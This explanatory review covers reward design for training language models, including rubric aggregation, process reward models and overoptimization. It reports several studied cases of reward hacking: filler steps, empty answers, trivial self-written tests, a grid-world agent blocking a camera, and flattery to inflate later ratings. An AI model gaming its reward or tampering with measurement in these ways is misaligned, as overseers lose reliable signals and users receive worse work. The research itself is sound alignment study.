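Here q is the estimated chance that the prerequisite holds, and r is the share of the credit that remains if it fails. Suppose the citation has a rating of 0.9, the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and r is 0.2. The adjusted rating is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If a criterion has several prerequisites, the formula multiplies the rating by one such factor for each.

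Lv and colleagues trained two small models on each reward and averaged their scores over three benchmarks.

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gating | Soft gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating, which denies credit to any part whose prerequisite is marked as failed, did worse than ignoring the dependencies. As with a rule that every step must pass, wrongly marking one part as failed can remove the credit for several good ones. Human raters also make this mistake, so a project that uses their ratings has the same reason to prefer partial deductions, at least where raters often disagree about the prerequisite.

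A weighted sum can also do better than an overall score. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and each story's rating on a criterion was the share of other stories it beat. The reward was a weighted average of these ratings. A model trained on this reward won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 57.5% for a model trained on single overall scores from a rubric. Comparing stories in pairs cancels any overall leniency in the judge's ratings and puts every criterion on the same scale. But Motwani and colleagues also introduced the criteria gradually during training, so the gain may have little to do with adding up separate criteria.

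### Missing content

None of these formulas can penalise an omission that nobody rated. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often judging models detect that an answer is incomplete. The questions were ambiguous, and their reference answers covered several possible meanings. Of the 400 answers, 200 copied the reference, and the other 200 contained only the first half of the short answers they should have covered.

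The judging models used four methods. They checked each claim in the answer against the reference, judged the answer as a whole with a rubric, checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference, or checked the claims in both directions. The table shows how many of the incomplete answers they marked as incomplete.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
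| Check the answer's claims | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Judge the whole with a rubric | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Check for the reference's claims | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |
| Check both | 80% | 61% | 52% |

Checking whether the answer's claims were true did worst because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true statements. The overall rubric caught more omissions, and checking whether the answer included the reference's claims caught the most. Doing both checks took the most text and still did worse than checking for the reference's claims alone, so rating more parts doesn't necessarily help.

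The comparison was slightly unfair to claim checking, because the rubric mentioned completeness and the main instructions for checking the answer's claims did not. But Zhang also tested claim-checking instructions that mentioned completeness, on a smaller sample, and the overall rubric still did better. Checking the reference had an advantage too, because the incomplete answers lacked exactly the kind of item this method is meant to detect.

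The best method also depends on the kind of error and on how strictly the labeller treats missing details. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the bad answers made false statements, checking the answer's claims was at least as accurate as the overall rubric for every model. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and was more forgiving about missing details, checking claims did slightly better than the overall rubric.

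The percentages come from models and may not apply to people. A doctor who checks an answer line by line may well notice a missing warning, even if the form has no item for it. But the doctor's noticing it affects the total only if the form includes a list of required points or a question about missing content. A serious omission must also be able to lower the final score substantially.

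## What models learn when trained on a summed score

A score can rank existing outputs well and still be a bad training target. When the set of outputs is fixed, mistakes in the scores act mostly as noise. During training, the model keeps producing new outputs and moves towards the ones that score highest, so it can learn to exploit any consistent mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about misapplied rubric criteria.

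Noise alone does limited harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where true quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected gain in true quality = reliability × gain in score

If reliability is 0.6 and a system picks an output that scores 10 points above average, the output's true quality is on average 6 points above average. With errors like these, selecting for higher scores always raises average true quality, but by less than it raises the score. If true quality falls while the score rises, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being largest for unusual outputs that people rarely rated.

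### Padding and stopping early

A summed score rewards padding whenever a useless step earns points. If a filler line earns 0.9 points, a hundred of them earn 90. If the typical step loses points instead, because raters are harsh or the formula subtracts a penalty for each step, the model scores best by writing as few steps as possible.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this padding with filler steps in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematical problems, giving it 5 points for each correct final answer. In some runs they also added a PRM's score for every step, up to 1 point per step. Six filler steps scored at 0.9 each would earn 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

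The model soon began writing many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. For a problem about a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve" as separate steps, and the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were single words or an emoji. The PRM scored those between 0.12 and 0.20, but even these raised the total, which reached 146.

A fixed penalty for each step does not reliably prevent padding. When the researchers added nonsense steps to a correct solution and applied the penalty, the padded version still got the higher total. If the penalty is smaller than the score of a filler step, adding filler still raises the total, but a larger one also penalizes useful steps.

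Two other remedies worked. One caps each step's reward at zero:

reward for a step = the smaller of (PRM score − threshold) and 0

With a threshold of 0.7, a step scored 0.9 adds nothing to the total and a step scored 0.4 subtracts 0.3. Adding more steps therefore can't raise the total. But an empty solution scores as high as a flawless one, so the reward for correct answers has to train the model to attempt the problem.

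The other remedy subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. If the PRM scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. The total from any step before the last equals that step's own score, however many steps follow.

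| Reward used in training | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and an ORM's score | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and capped step scores | 30.3% |
| Right answers and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Right answers, with both remedies | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy fell sharply in later passes. The remedies prevented this drop, but even together they raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over training on right answers alone. The case for step rewards here is therefore weak, at least where a program can check the answer.

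### Crediting only the worst step

The PRM in that experiment was trained on step labels derived from sampled continuations, and such labels are often wrong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels, and summing failed there too. Their PRM was still good at choosing among finished solutions. When it picked from 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, using a rule close to taking the minimum step score, 62.6% of its choices were right, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

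Suppose a solution has two planning steps scoring 0.9 and 0.8, followed by two calculation attempts scoring −0.6 and −0.3. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues instead credit every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and give the steps after it no credit.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
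|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Calculate (wrong) | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Calculate (wrong) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Training on the summed score encourages the opening plan and discourages the calculation. A model gets 1.7 points if it stops after planning and 0.8 if it continues to the calculation, and in training the model learned to talk about problems without solving them. Training on the lowest step rating discourages everything that led to the mistake, and adding steps can't raise that score.

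Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 problems and tested it on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Answer checks only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, with answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 updates, even when the researchers added answer checks. When they used the minimum instead, the model matched the accuracy of training on answer checks in only about 30% as many updates. Nine-tenths of the combined reward's lead over answer checks comes from one set of 40 problems, so its score of 53.3 is less impressive than it looks. But the combined reward also came first with two other starting models.

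Using the minimum step score as the reward only delayed reward hacking. After 270 updates, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you." or nothing, while its reward kept rising. (The 49.3 comes from the best version saved during training.) The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so a harmless remark gets a good score even if no solution follows. In the example above, stopping after the plan would raise the minimum from −0.6 to 0.8. Scoring by the worst step removes the reward for padding, but a model can still avoid a bad step by not attempting the problem. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

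Cheng and colleagues also tested a version that subtracted the average step reward of the model's other solutions from each step's reward. If two solutions started with the same total, the one with more steps lost more. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which made step-by-step scoring pointless.

### Easy criteria that make up for a missed one

A rubric has a fixed number of criteria, so a model can't earn unlimited points by padding, but it can still collect the easy points and neglect the hard ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study of medical rubrics in which one overall score did better than a sum, describes how this happens. Its reward was the usual weighted sum, with negative weights for things to avoid. In a rubric with ten criteria of equal weight, reminding someone to drink water adds 0.1 to the reward, the same as correctly deciding that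 they need an ambulance, but the reminder is much easier to learn.

Training on the sum raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria by 5.5 points, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In separate runs, most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 updates. Answers became about four times as long. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

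*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests several explanations other than the sum:

- Limiting length made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1.
- A penalty for drifting from the starting model restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.
- Training a model to imitate answers from the same dataset, without a reward, gave a score of 66.3, so the medical data were not the cause.

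The proposed remedy builds on the grouping described earlier, in which a group of criteria earns points only if all of them are met. Suppose three of the ten criteria, the easy reminder and two hard ones, form a group. If the model meets each hard criterion 30% of the time, independently, always adding the reminder is worth at most 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Once it meets each of them 90% of the time, the reminder is worth up to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24. Training therefore gives little reward for learning the easy part before the hard ones.

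Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's points for errors such as delaying urgent care. The summed score had no penalty for recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, but with the groups and clauses, adding such a recommendation lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

The remedy raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still increases it. The effect of summing also depends on the task. A similar measure of appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine and 11 in science, but rose by 16 in writing. AI models did all the judging, so nobody knows how doctors would have rated the trained models' answers.

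Two other designs limit this kind of compensation. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an output fails any essential criterion. Lv and colleagues use soft gating, which reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisite is doubtful. Compared with a plain sum, this cut the credit that criteria earned without their prerequisites by 96.5%. Models trained with their hard gating were worse than those trained with the sum, so a strict rule like Yu and colleagues' probably needs very accurate judgments of the essential criteria.

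### Overoptimizing an overall score

Reward models that learn from whole-output choices fail under pressure too. To measure this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large reward model stand in for people. Its choices between outputs trained smaller reward models, and its own scores served as the true quality. When they optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, true quality rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the results fitted

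true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of 16 outputs gives a true quality of 0.99, the best of 1,400 gives 1.25 and the best of 22,000 gives 1.20. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls as d grows.

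Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not raise the true quality reached at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, as in the medical experiment. But the stand-in was trained on human preferences, so any bias toward long answers it had learned counted as true quality. The decline could start earlier if real people judged quality.

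Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the best achievable gain that grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain follows that curve exactly, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The curve fitted their experimental results well with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They too used a stand-in for people, and they selected among sampled outputs instead of training a model.

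Models trained on overall scores can also learn bad habits. The strong reward model that favoured length, flattery and vagueness more than people do would probably encourage all three in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality also declined when models were trained directly on people's choices, without a reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

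Few experiments have trained models on both kinds of reward under the same conditions. In the study by Gao, Xu and colleagues, adding an ORM's score had no effect while adding summed step scores ruined the model, but the labels for both came from automatic checks. In the medical study, one overall score did less damage than the sum of the same criteria, but both came from AI judges. Wu, Hu and colleagues used human labels for both in their experiment on factual questions, and the summed rewards did at least as well. But they compared finished models, so we can't tell which reward would have failed first if training had continued.

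### Influencing later ratings

Safety researchers have another reason to favour judging steps, largely unrelated to accuracy. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the AI research group Ought, argues that a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually game the outcome measure, for instance by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead approve each part of the work because they understand why it is right, the system has no outcome measure to game.

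Uesato and colleagues apply the argument to an assistant that works with the same person repeatedly. If training rewards the person's total satisfaction, the assistant may learn to steer them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If training rewards each action only for its own rating, the assistant gains no reward from changing what the person wants later. Such influence could still happen, but training wouldn't encourage it. Penalizing manipulation directly, by contrast, works only when somebody can detect it.

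Adding up the ratings brings back the incentive to influence later ratings. Suppose an assistant helps someone with six tasks in a row, and the person rates each one. On the first task, the assistant can give frank advice, or it can flatter the person so that they rate the later tasks more generously.

| First task | Its own rating | Each of the five later ratings | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
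| Frank advice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4.30 | 0.70 |
| Flattery | 0.75 | 0.90 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

The frank advice is better when judged by its own rating, but flattery has the higher sum and the higher minimum, so crediting the worst step does not remove the incentive to flatter. The method that uses differences between step scores removes this incentive for the ratings, because it credits each step before the last with that step's own score. If the method also rewards the final result, a step can still gain by influencing that result. A single verdict at the end of the day has the same weakness as the sum, because the person's mood affects it too.

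*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose each step to maximize that step's reward plus all expected later rewards, so it has an incentive to control the later ones. The paper's method removes that incentive by training each step only on its immediate reward plus a rater's forecast of how useful the step will be.

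In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote the program. An AI judge rated whether the test cases were correct, and the program's reward was mainly the share of those tests it passed. When the program's reward also counted towards the test-writing step, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on proper tests. When the program's reward did not count towards the test-writing step, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The task had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

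In a longer test, an agent in a simple grid world earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using data from the original project, that agents used this trick in 91.5% of attempts under ordinary training and in none under the step-by-step method.

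Those agents received exact forecasts of how useful each step would be, which real raters can't give. Heath then replaced the forecasts with a learned model of approval. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact forecasts. Heath trained it very briefly, so it may have been too unskilled to learn to block the camera.

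The ratings also have to be forecasts, made without seeing how the task turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues rated a step by letting a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result, the hacking returned. Step labels from sampled continuations are made in nearly the same way, so they probably lose this safety benefit, while a person's opinion of whether a step looks sensible keeps it. Raters can still be fooled by a single step. A flattering reply may get a high rating immediately, and a program can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

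The method also keeps a model from learning plans whose value people can't foresee, because the model learns only from their forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly catch by monitoring.
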